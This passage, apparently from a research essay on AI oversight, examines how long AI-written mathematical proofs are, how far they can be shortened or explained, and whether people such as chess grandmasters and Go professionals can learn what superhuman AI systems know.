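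The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. To check the steps, they ran several proof checkers written by different programmers in different languages, so that a bug in one was unlikely to hide a mistake from all of them. One of these checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

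People did very little of this work, because experts had already vetted the one short statement whose wording mattered. A proof ten times as long would have taken more machine time but no more human steps. Anyone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true therefore had a short answer, with good grounds, within a day, but there was almost no explanation of why it is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

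Alpöge said he had not published a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he called that figure a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), which gives the real length as 60,000 pages. He had not expected to produce anything readable, so he had made the document as long as he could. He also wrote of the argument, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Later reductions therefore partly reflect how hurried the first version was. A careful AI-written proof might shrink much less.

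### What trimming could not remove

Volunteers began work on the code at once. Jay describes a project called rh-trim, which mapped how the parts of the code depend on one another and found that the final argument is only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest builds the tools the argument uses, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. The length of a proof therefore depends heavily on what its reader already has. If Mathlib had contained all those theories, Alpöge could have released about 1.2 million lines without changing the argument.

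The volunteers then tried to delete everything that the final theorem did not use. Their tools could remove at most about 8 per cent, and the reduced version never compiled. By 26 November, later efforts by the community had cut 17,507,967 lines to 13,737,791, a reduction of about a fifth, according to *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026). Dehaye is a mathematician who was working on a shorter proof himself.

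This proof used nearly all of its own code, but that did not show how much code the theorem needs. Deleting unused code leaves a proof's basic approach unchanged, and a different approach might be much shorter even if the current one depends on every remaining step.

### A rewrite in five days

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems, named *grh-lean*. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, with direction and suggestions from Sernau and colleagues. The proof has two editions, one for reading and one that is as short as the team could make it. Published line counts differ because only some include comments and blank lines. The reading times below assume one line a minute and a 2,000-hour working year.

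| Version | All lines | Code only | Time to read all lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,507,967 | about 15 million | 146 years |
| Volunteers' trimmed version, 26 November | 13,737,791 | no figure | 114 years |
| Readable rewrite, 25 November | 477,927 | about 300,000 | 4 years |
| Compact rewrite, 25 November | about 113,000 | about 76,000 | 11 months |

Rubinstein checked the compact edition on the University of Waterloo's computers. Six proof checkers accepted it. Its theorems are identical to the originals, so nobody had to reconsider what the statements mean.

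Jay reports Sernau's brief account of the method. The team expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and made the result compact again. Proofs grow enormously under cut elimination because the expansion is permanent, but here it was temporary and allowed simplifications across files. For example, if one file proves a bound for even numbers and another proves it in the same way for odd numbers, neither contains anything to delete, but one proof can replace both once the two arguments are side by side. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. One of these let the team discard everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, which concerns number systems built from roots of 1.

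Tidier background theory accounts for only part of the reduction. If rh-trim's 6.6 per cent is a share of lines, the original's final argument was about ten times as long as the whole compact edition, including its tools. So most of the original's length came from its method of proof rather than from the theorem itself, even after allowing for Alpöge's haste.

The compact edition is still long. Jay estimated that it corresponds to a paper of under 1,300 pages by scaling down from 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge later called a joke. Scaling from 60,000 pages instead gives about 310, which is probably too low because compact code contains more per line. Both estimates assume a reader who knows a great deal of number theory. When Jay wrote on 26 November, no mathematician had read the rewrite in full, and no paper accompanied it.

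### Whether the proof can shrink further

Progress then stopped abruptly. Volunteers switched from improving the original to improving the readable edition, and by the morning of 27 November they had merged more than 2,000 further changes into it. Dehaye found that the edition still had about 480,000 lines, and that the number of definitions and lemmas behind the final theorem had fallen by only 1.5 per cent.

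Dehaye reads this plateau as a local minimum, a point from which no small change helps but a large one might, though a defender of the growing regime could take it as the theorem's true length. The days before the rewrite support Dehaye's reading, because trimming had seemed close to its limit then too, when the proof was some 30 times longer. Another hint comes from a developer whom Jay quotes. Working alone with an OpenAI model on a 100-dollar subscription, the developer had finished about 70 per cent of a short version in 35,000 lines when Sernau's appeared. At that rate the whole version would have taken 50,000 lines, although the missing part may have been the hardest.

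Logicians have proved minimum proof lengths mainly for artificial statements, so no one can use this method to settle whether long AI-written proofs can be shortened. Finding a shorter proof refutes the claim that the original had to be long. But even if no one finds one for a century, a better idea may still make the proof shorter.

The two editions also show that shortening a proof can conflict with explaining it. Even without its comments, the edition for readers has about four times as much code as the compact one. Dehaye complains that the condensed proof relies at one point on a positive number that it never computes. The proof only requires the number to be positive, but Dehaye thinks its value matters for understanding how the primes relate to the rest of the theory.

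### Short accounts of a long proof

People did not wait for the code to become readable. An illustrated atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), gives the whole strategy in three steps:

1. Results from arithmetic put an upper limit on a certain weighted count of primes. The limit holds throughout very long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and such stretches occur as far out as anyone cares to look.
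2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the vertical line, the count would have to break the limit somewhere in those stretches. There is therefore no such zero.
3. A known symmetry pairs every zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

A reader with some university mathematics can follow this outline, which correctly places all the difficulty in the first step but gives no reason to believe it. The proof of that step uses chains of constructions called theta lifts, and the length of a chain grows with the square root of the numbers under study.

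Longer accounts give more detail but also accept some steps without proof. Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, had a 164-page guide ready on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett lists two shorter texts: a 45-page outline of the rewritten proof by Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that states exactly which steps it accepts without proof.

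These texts can be short because the Lean proof exists. A mathematician can read the 73 pages for the ideas and rely on the computer for the rest. This combines two of the three views, with a brief explanation for the part worth understanding and a certificate for the part that is too long. It works only if the text and the code contain the same argument. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean version of OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. The theorem can still be true in such a case, but the written proof doesn't reliably explain why the computer accepted the formal one.

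On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Landymore compared its length with Alpöge's 60,000 pages. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. An argument can always be shorter if it assumes what it sets out to prove, so the length of Masullo's draft is not evidence of how long a proof has to be.

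### AI results that arrived short

Some AI-written proofs did not need shortening. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space (roughly, an infinite matrix acting on the vectors of a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that does not. Its five pages are enough for a reader who knows functional analysis.

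An AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is short enough to check by hand. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Each map has a determinant that measures how much it stretches space near each point. This map's determinant is 1 everywhere, and a second polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial map that undoes it. To refute this, someone needs to give a map, show that its determinant is a nonzero constant, and give two different inputs with the same output, since no map can then recover the input from the output.

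Both conjectures were disproved by a single example, which often makes a good certificate. A claim about every possible case is harder to certify briefly. In late November Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI published proofs of such a claim, known as VP ≠ VNP. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, it concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Computers can find determinants quickly even for large tables. The proofs establish that no method of the kind in question can do this for permanents, so they rule out infinitely many methods. Both companies nevertheless released ordinary papers alongside their Lean proofs. A difficult universal claim can therefore come with a written argument from the start, regardless of what happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

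### Older proofs

Mathematicians were shortening each other's proofs long before AI. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took about 500 pages to argue that no general formula, using only arithmetic and roots, solves equations of the fifth degree. The argument had a gap, and most of his contemporaries ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel's ideas allowed a much shorter proof, which he published in 1824. But he was paying for the printing, so he condensed the proof to six pages that few people could follow. A longer version came out two years later.

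A more recent case concerns endless lists in which each entry is +1 or −1. In any such list, one can choose a step, such as 3, and add up the entries in positions 3, 6, 9 and so on, stopping at any point. Paul Erdős conjectured that for every list and every limit, some sum of this kind is farther from zero than the limit. No list of 12 entries can keep all these sums between −1 and 1, which a person can verify by hand. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a program to show that a list can keep them between −2 and 2 for 1,160 entries but not 1,161. The program's proof filled 13 gigabytes. A year later Terence Tao proved the conjecture for every limit, in a paper of ordinary length that people can read.

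Tao's short proof largely supports the view that a proof's length depends on the route taken to the result, since it covers infinitely many limits while the long proof covers only one. But Tao's argument does not yield the number 1,161. It explains why long lists must fail without showing at what length, so someone who needs that exact figure still depends on the computer's search. Decisions about a reservoir also tend to require specific figures. A short theory may explain why storms stall over the valley, but the safe water level for a particular dam in a particular week comes from a long calculation that has no summary.

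The longest human proofs have also grown. As a rough rule, 100 pages made a proof unusually long in 1900, 200 pages in 1950 and 500 in 2000, and the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000. Mathematicians shorten individual proofs and then use them to reach harder theorems, so the longest new proofs can keep getting longer even if every proof is eventually shortened. This matters for oversight because a shorter explanation found twenty years later does not help an overseer who has to decide now.

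### From the first proof to the right one

Tao uses the word "digestion" for the work that turns a proof into something people understand. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), published on the day of Alpöge's release, lists three AI-assisted results from most to least digested. The first two show that the flow of an idealised fluid can start smoothly and break down after a finite time. The result for the Euler equations, which leave out friction, had a human-readable proof as well as a Lean version. The paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, was technically readable and followed one of the routes experts had expected, but still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last because it had only Lean code. Alpöge worked on all three. The ranking partly reflects how much writing the authors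 had done before they published, and perhaps also how difficult the results were.

McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao listed what should follow the generation of a proof: exposition, refereeing, publication and finally "canonicalization", when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao called the last stage the most valuable, and argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs. On this account, a long first proof is normal, and its length is a poor guide to the length of the eventual explanation. Tao was less confident that AI systems can do the digesting. He described their record on exposition as "decidedly mixed", because they tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

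People have caught up with AI in at least one case. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. The same month, Tao's *An experimental AI-math challenge* invited readers to explore arguments that rule out Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalised hypothesis. Tao's stated aim was to use AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it.

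In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede doubt that the Riemann proof was an achievement. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share its ideas. Until recently, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping what made it true, and other people could then use the same ideas elsewhere. Readers also had a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle each of them could check the proof alone. Formal code that no one understands provides neither benefit in the usual way.

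Their argument is persuasive about what mathematicians want from proofs, but it is less relevant to whether a theorem is safe to rely on. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof using the scripts that Rubinstein published, which requires trusting some software but not Alpöge. Their argument also depends on the proof staying unintelligible, and there are early signs that it may not. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems, provided three published theorems hold. This is weak evidence of human understanding, because an AI system can extend a method that no person understands. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, explain the proof.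 According to Torres, however, Scott Aaronson thought that the proof would stand but that distilling its ideas would take years.

The Riemann hypothesis is also close to the most favourable case possible. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Dehaye counted more than 6,000 merged contributions to the public code in a week, on top of the resources that Anthropic put into the rewrite. OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres, and few of those are likely to attract many contributors. Historical examples have the same bias, because people remember Abel's six pages and forget the long proofs that nobody bothered to improve. A gate schedule for one dam on one night would attract no volunteers, so the length of its explanation would depend on whether an AI system could shorten it using few resources. Claude wrote every line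 of Sernau's rewrite, which suggests that this may be possible, but the work took several days and began from an argument already known to be correct.

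## What measurements of whole collections of AI proofs show

The Riemann proof is a single, unusual case. Aryal compared tens of thousands of AI-written proofs with human-written ones. The main sample contains about 36,000 theorems from 96 projects, drawn at random from the 524 in OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics. Three smaller AI-written collections cover a result about packing spheres, the 2025 Putnam competition for university students and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The human-written proofs come from Mathlib and two research projects written to prove particular results.

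A Lean proof is a list of commands, which Lean turns into a tree of logical steps before checking it. Aryal counted the steps in the tree, so names, comments and line breaks didn't affect the count.

### Counting the repeats

Suppose a proof uses the same 20-step argument three times and has 10 other steps. Written out in full, it takes 70 steps. Proving the argument once and referring back to it takes 34: 20 for the argument, 10 for the other steps, 1 to name the argument and 3 to cite it. This cuts the length by about half, so on Aryal's measure, which counts halvings, the proof has roughly one halving of compression available. An author who writes the argument out every time realizes none of it. If another repeated piece offered a second halving, an author who captured only the first would realize 50 per cent of the available compression.

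For real proofs, Aryal removed every intermediate claim by cut elimination, then searched the expanded proof for repeated pieces worth naming. The table compares what authors saved with what this search could save, for proofs of at least 10 steps.

| Collection | Compression realized | Compression realized without automation | Proofs that are larger because of their intermediate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
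| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing (AI) | 14% | 33% | 50% |
| Putnam (AI) | 30% | no figure | 67% |
| Olympiad (AI, 29 proofs) | 33% | no figure | 55% |

Automation here means commands that make Lean find a routine argument by itself, such as a proof of a fact about whole numbers. Lean writes the whole argument into the tree, often with many repeats, and the author cannot name anything inside it. The figures without automation are therefore a fairer test of the author.

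An intermediate claim saves steps only if the proof uses it more than once. Naming and citing a 20-step argument that is used only once adds two steps and saves none. In OpenAI's library, 82 per cent of intermediate claims are used only once, compared with 74 per cent in Mathlib. The libraries differ more in how many proofs contain intermediate claims, with 47 per cent of OpenAI's proofs containing at least one, against 17 per cent of Mathlib's. Among the proofs that contain them, intermediate claims increase the size of about 85 per cent of OpenAI's and 76 per cent of Mathlib's. A claim used once can still show a reader where the argument is going, so the extra steps do not necessarily make a proof harder to follow.

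### First impressions that failed

According to *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026), Terence Tao has observed that AI agents tend to write much longer proofs than a person would. In Aryal's data, OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's but about as long as those in human research projects. A theorem takes 27 steps in OpenAI's median project, 18.5 in Mathlib's and 29 in the human research projects. Most of the difference between OpenAI and Mathlib comes from automation, which appears in 21 per cent of OpenAI's proofs and 4 per cent of Mathlib's.

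OpenAI's proofs also looked more compressible than Mathlib's. Without automation, the remaining difference comes from repeats that nobody named, because the authors' own claims could save about as much in both. The difference in savings between OpenAI's lemmas and Mathlib's was no longer significant with 94 projects, though OpenAI's had seemed to save more in the first 67.

The gap in realized compression remained after these checks. It also appeared when Aryal compared proofs of similar size, so the difficulty of organizing long proofs does not fully explain it. Aryal tested the measuring program against theorems that its results had to obey. One theorem seemed to fail for more than half of the Mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two errors in the program. After further corrections, the theorem held every time.

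The smaller collections are weaker evidence. When Aryal compiled everything against one version of Mathlib, 67 per cent of the Olympiad theorems and 20 per cent of the sphere-packing theorems no longer worked. Long proofs break more often, so short proofs are overrepresented in the remaining samples.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) found a similar pattern in four other AI-written libraries. Proofs in these libraries contain between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in Mathlib and two other human-written libraries. But the Mathlib community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which average 0.89, so some of the difference may come from writing a proof for a single purpose. That does not explain why the AI-written libraries mark 14 to 37 per cent of their items as private, which stops other files from using them, while the archive marks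 only 3.3 per cent.

### A tenth shorter

The waste is smaller than the realized shares suggest. By Aryal's averages, dropping every useless claim and naming every repeat worth naming would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by about 10 per cent and a typical Mathlib proof by about 2 per cent. Even if names and citations added no length, the reduction for OpenAI's proofs would be only about 20 per cent. Cutting a proof from 1,000 steps to 900 is unlikely to make it understandable to an overseer who could not follow the original.

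This is little support for the view that explanations stay bounded, because removing repeats leaves most of the length. The private items and the low rate of reuse are some support for the view that explanations keep growing. If every new result brings its own lemmas, learning the old ones helps an overseer less. However, neither study orders its collections by the capability of the system that wrote them, so neither can show that length rises with the capability gap. The waste hardly matters to an overseer who only wants a certificate.

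Aryal's method also finds only identical repeats. A mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that covers several different cases, and the method cannot detect that one lemma could replace them all. It also cannot find a new approach like the one that shortened the Riemann proof.

### Shortening by machine

Tools that search for different proofs shorten them much more. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a model trained to simplify long AI-written proofs. As Aryal notes, it more than halved their length on competition problems. *Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reduction, in a contest to shorten 60 Lean proofs from several sources. An OpenAI model proposed rewrites, Lean checked and measured each one, and the program kept only improvements. The proofs' total length fell from 85,453 tokens to 11,356, at a model cost of less than 3 dollars per proof.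 This suggests that shortening the justification for one night's gate schedule would not require volunteers, at least if the justification were a formal proof.

The most striking case was a 1964 Putnam problem about collections of subsets of a finite set. If every two subsets in a collection overlap, and no other subset can be added without breaking this rule, the collection contains exactly half of all the subsets. The model replaced the original 1,754-token proof with a 27-token proof that applies an existing Mathlib theorem about such collections. The new proof leaves almost nothing to follow beyond that theorem, which readers who don't already know it must learn or take on trust.

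More searching brought diminishing returns. When Rao and colleagues switched to a cheaper service and made about twice as many attempts for the same money, the average reduction in length rose only from 78.9 to 80.5 per cent. They think further progress needs proofs with a different structure. Small edits work less well on hard material. In *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026), repeated local edits shortened one set of competition proofs by 27.5 per cent, but a model trained on such edits shortened 19 Putnam proofs by only 5.5 per cent.

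### Lines of Lean and steps for a reader

All these measurements count something in Lean, but explanation length counts statements that an overseer can judge. The two can differ in either direction.

*Lean Refactor* (2026) compares two proofs of a school competition problem. The task is to find a − d, where a, b, c and d are whole numbers that multiply to 40,320 and satisfy ab + a + b = 524, bc + b + c = 146 and cd + c + d = 104. The shorter proof has Lean try hundreds of values of b, and doesn't show why the answer is 10. The longer one, at more than 130 lines, works out each number and compiles over 20 times faster. A person could improve on both by adding 1 to both sides of each equation, which turns the first into (a + 1)(b + 1) = 525 and the others into similar products. A few lines of factoring then give a = 24, b = 20, c = 6 and d = 14.

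A Lean proof usually needs more detail than a proof written for people. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), an ordinary paper adapted from AI-written Lean proofs, describes how Lean proofs include "obvious" bookkeeping that mathematicians leave out. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) examines a proof whose formal version has at least ten times as many separate statements as the informal one.

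Sometimes a few lines of Lean need a long explanation. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, studied ten AI-written proofs from OpenAI and found that a person needs to read only the 0.263 per cent of the code that states what the proofs establish. For a conjecture by Alain Connes, this is 223 lines. But judging whether those lines express what Connes meant takes a specialist in the field who reads Lean fluently and can spend days on the task.

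Readability can also improve while length barely changes. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) reorders the steps of a proof, without removing any, so that a reader has fewer results to remember at once. In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reorganized AI-written Putnam proofs around reusable lemmas. On 96 of them, the readability score averaged 4.18, compared with 3.67 for a standard rewriting tool, while the files lost only 6.5 per cent of their words. An AI judge gave the scores, and it agreed with human reviewers about which version was better in 75 per cent of the cases they checked.

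Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a library of ideas that its readers share. This measure is closer to explanation length, provided the library holds what the overseer knows, but Mathlib contains far more than any one person knows.

### Euclid's theorems, proved again

Proofs in ordinary language avoid some of these problems. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model was given only its statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions allowed in the proof. The human baseline for comparison was Thomas Heath's English translation.

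Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of earlier results that both cite by the number that at least one cites. For example, two proofs that cite five different results between them and share two have a similarity of 0.4. The three Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 with each other, but 0.37 with Heath. Part of that difference comes from the runs using the same model, though different models also resembled each other more than they resembled Heath.

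The AI-written proofs argue more directly from first principles than Heath's do. About 40 per cent of the citations in the Opus proofs are to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 per cent in Heath. For Proposition 18 of Book V, which concerns ratios, Heath's proof cites three earlier theorems, while the AI-written proof works from the definition of equal ratios and cites none of them. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference. Part of the gap arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath often left the basics unstated. But even when Li and colleagues counted only citations of earlier propositions, the models cited ones further back than Heath did. This pattern resembles a mild form of proving things without lemmas.

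### Growth with difficulty or a different style

The Opus proofs took a different route from Heath's in 27 per cent of cases. This share rose from 10 per cent for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69 per cent for those with the longest. It also rose with the number of results the human proof cites and the number available to cite.

A constant difference in style would make AI reasoning diverge further from human reasoning on harder theorems, which is also what a defender of the growing regime might expect. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of leaving Heath's route at each main step, on easy and hard propositions alike, it will leave the route somewhere in 27 per cent of three-step proofs and 65 per cent of ten-step proofs. A different route also need not be longer or harder to follow. The study measured the complexity of the theorems, not the capability gap, and had no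 readers try to follow the proofs.

Comparing the models shows no clear sign that proofs get longer as capability increases. Heath's proofs average 314 words, and those of Opus 4.6 average 568. The two newer and more capable models fall on either side of Opus, with Fable 5.1 at 702 words and GPT-6 Astra at 375. Fable used the most words even though it stayed closest to Heath's arguments, departing from them in only 7 per cent of cases, against 35 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

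Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, found similar variety among 13 models on 382 competition problems. They had another model cut every word it could from each correct solution without changing the argument. Solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro were 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions, while GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate model and among the most concise. Across all the models, accuracy and conciseness were only weakly related. It therefore seems that developers could reduce some of this wordiness. However, a strong instruction to be concise lowered the share of correct and complete solutions by a median of 10.9 percentage points, because the models began to leave out necessary steps.

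## Whether people can learn what a stronger system knows

Shortening an explanation helps only readers who already understand the ideas it relies on, such as the stalling index in the reservoir example. If overseers can learn such ideas about as fast as systems come up with them, explanations can stay short, because each new one can assume more knowledge. Chess and Go are good places to look for evidence, since programs have beaten the best players at both games for years and professionals have a strong incentive to learn from them.

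### The human window

Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI research, held that people can use a procedure only if it falls within a "human window". *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes this window as depending on how much a brain can compute and store. Suppose a reservoir has ten gauges, each with ten possible readings. A table giving the right gate setting for every combination needs almost no calculation, but it has ten billion rows to remember. The equations of fluid flow fit on a page, but nobody can solve them by hand before a storm arrives. A rule such as "open the gates if the soil is saturated and the lake is within two metres of the top" falls between these extremes, so people can use it.

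Chess has both extremes too. The rules fit on a page and in principle determine the result of every position, but working it out would take an impossible amount of calculation. An endgame tablebase lists the result and the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build one by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards. By 2005 they had covered every position with up to six pieces, including the kings, and they later added a seventh. In some seven-piece positions, the winning side needs more than 500 perfect moves.

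Nobody has found a summary that would let a person play these longest wins. Unlike the reservoir operator, a chess player already knows every term involved, but the moves follow no plan that experts recognise. Researchers have used programs to condense simpler endgames into decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the board. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

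Some endings are easier to learn well enough to win. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves while a computer defended perfectly using such a table. He failed, studied the ending for a few weeks, and then won on the 50th move from a position that perfect play wins in 31.

Tablebases are perhaps the best candidate for knowledge that has no short summary, although nobody has proved that such a summary is impossible. They are also unusual, because they list every position and so can be built without finding patterns. A neural network has limited room, so it has to rely on patterns that cover many positions at once, which gives people more to learn from.

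### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network, although it was not trained on human games. This gives some support to Wentworth's conjecture that different minds settle on similar summaries. The finding doesn't show whether people can learn the concepts they don't already have.

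Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such concepts and teach them. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, because choosing well there probably required something the program had learned late in training. To find candidate concepts, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for simple patterns in the network's activity that were stronger all the way along the chosen line.

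They kept a candidate concept only if a weaker network could learn it. This network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then had to improve on others it had not seen. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both.

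Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved one set of puzzles, looked at AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a description of the concepts or told them which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
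|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply at least 0.3. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported error suggests, though the gain is probably still more than chance. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set may have been easier, or that the first may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general.

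In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without that weakness, the sacrifice loses. A few sentences are enough to explain this to a chess player, but the puzzles for one concept had no obvious common thread, and the researchers say their own descriptions may not capture what connects them.

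The experiment provides little information about the concepts that failed the first filter. Many were probably familiar, useless or specific to a single position, which are good reasons to drop them. Others may have been valuable but too hard for the student, and the paper does not report how many. If one candidate in ten were valuable but too hard, AlphaZero would have about six times as many valuable concepts that the student could not learn as concepts that passed both filters. A person might learn some of those by asking questions, which the student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, could not do. The search also covered only patterns of a simple mathematical form.

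*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp" in its preprint abstract. The published version drops that phrase from the abstract and calls the human results a proof of concept. The later wording fits the evidence better, because four of the best players in the world learned part of a small selection of that knowledge and still missed about half of the puzzles.

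### What professional Go players picked up

A study of Go used a far larger sample and no filter. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move it would have chosen instead. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

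The quality of Go play hardly changed for 66 years. It then rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other strong programs appeared in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The first move to do so had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves. These departing moves then improved by about 1.1 points while other moves improved by about 0.6, which narrowed the gap to about 0.1 points.

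Several checks suggest that the players did more than memorise the programs' moves. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, also improved. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, yet play between moves 21 and 50 also improved. Replies improved even when an opponent had just departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

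Professionals therefore seem to have learned something general from programs that explained nothing in words. An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that people make better decisions when they can see a program's reasoning processes, such as the continuations it considers. Like Tao's digestion of proofs, this kind of learning took a whole community years of work. An operator with three days before a storm would have to rely on work that others had already done.

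Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the improvement and whether playing new moves was the reason for it, though the timing makes it very likely that the programs had some effect. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found that players learned from AI mostly in that part. They also used KataGo as a fixed standard, so the study shows that people moved closer to one program. It does not show whether people kept pace with newer programs, which determines whether the capability gap shrinks.

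### Explanations that leave people worse off

Ai and colleagues tested written explanations from a machine, which none of these players had to follow. The participants were beginners at a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned to win and expressed its strategy as logical rules, which the researchers turned into short texts and highlighted boards.

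The rules use the term "pair" for two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one pair. The strategy for winning in three moves includes this one and has seven rules in total.

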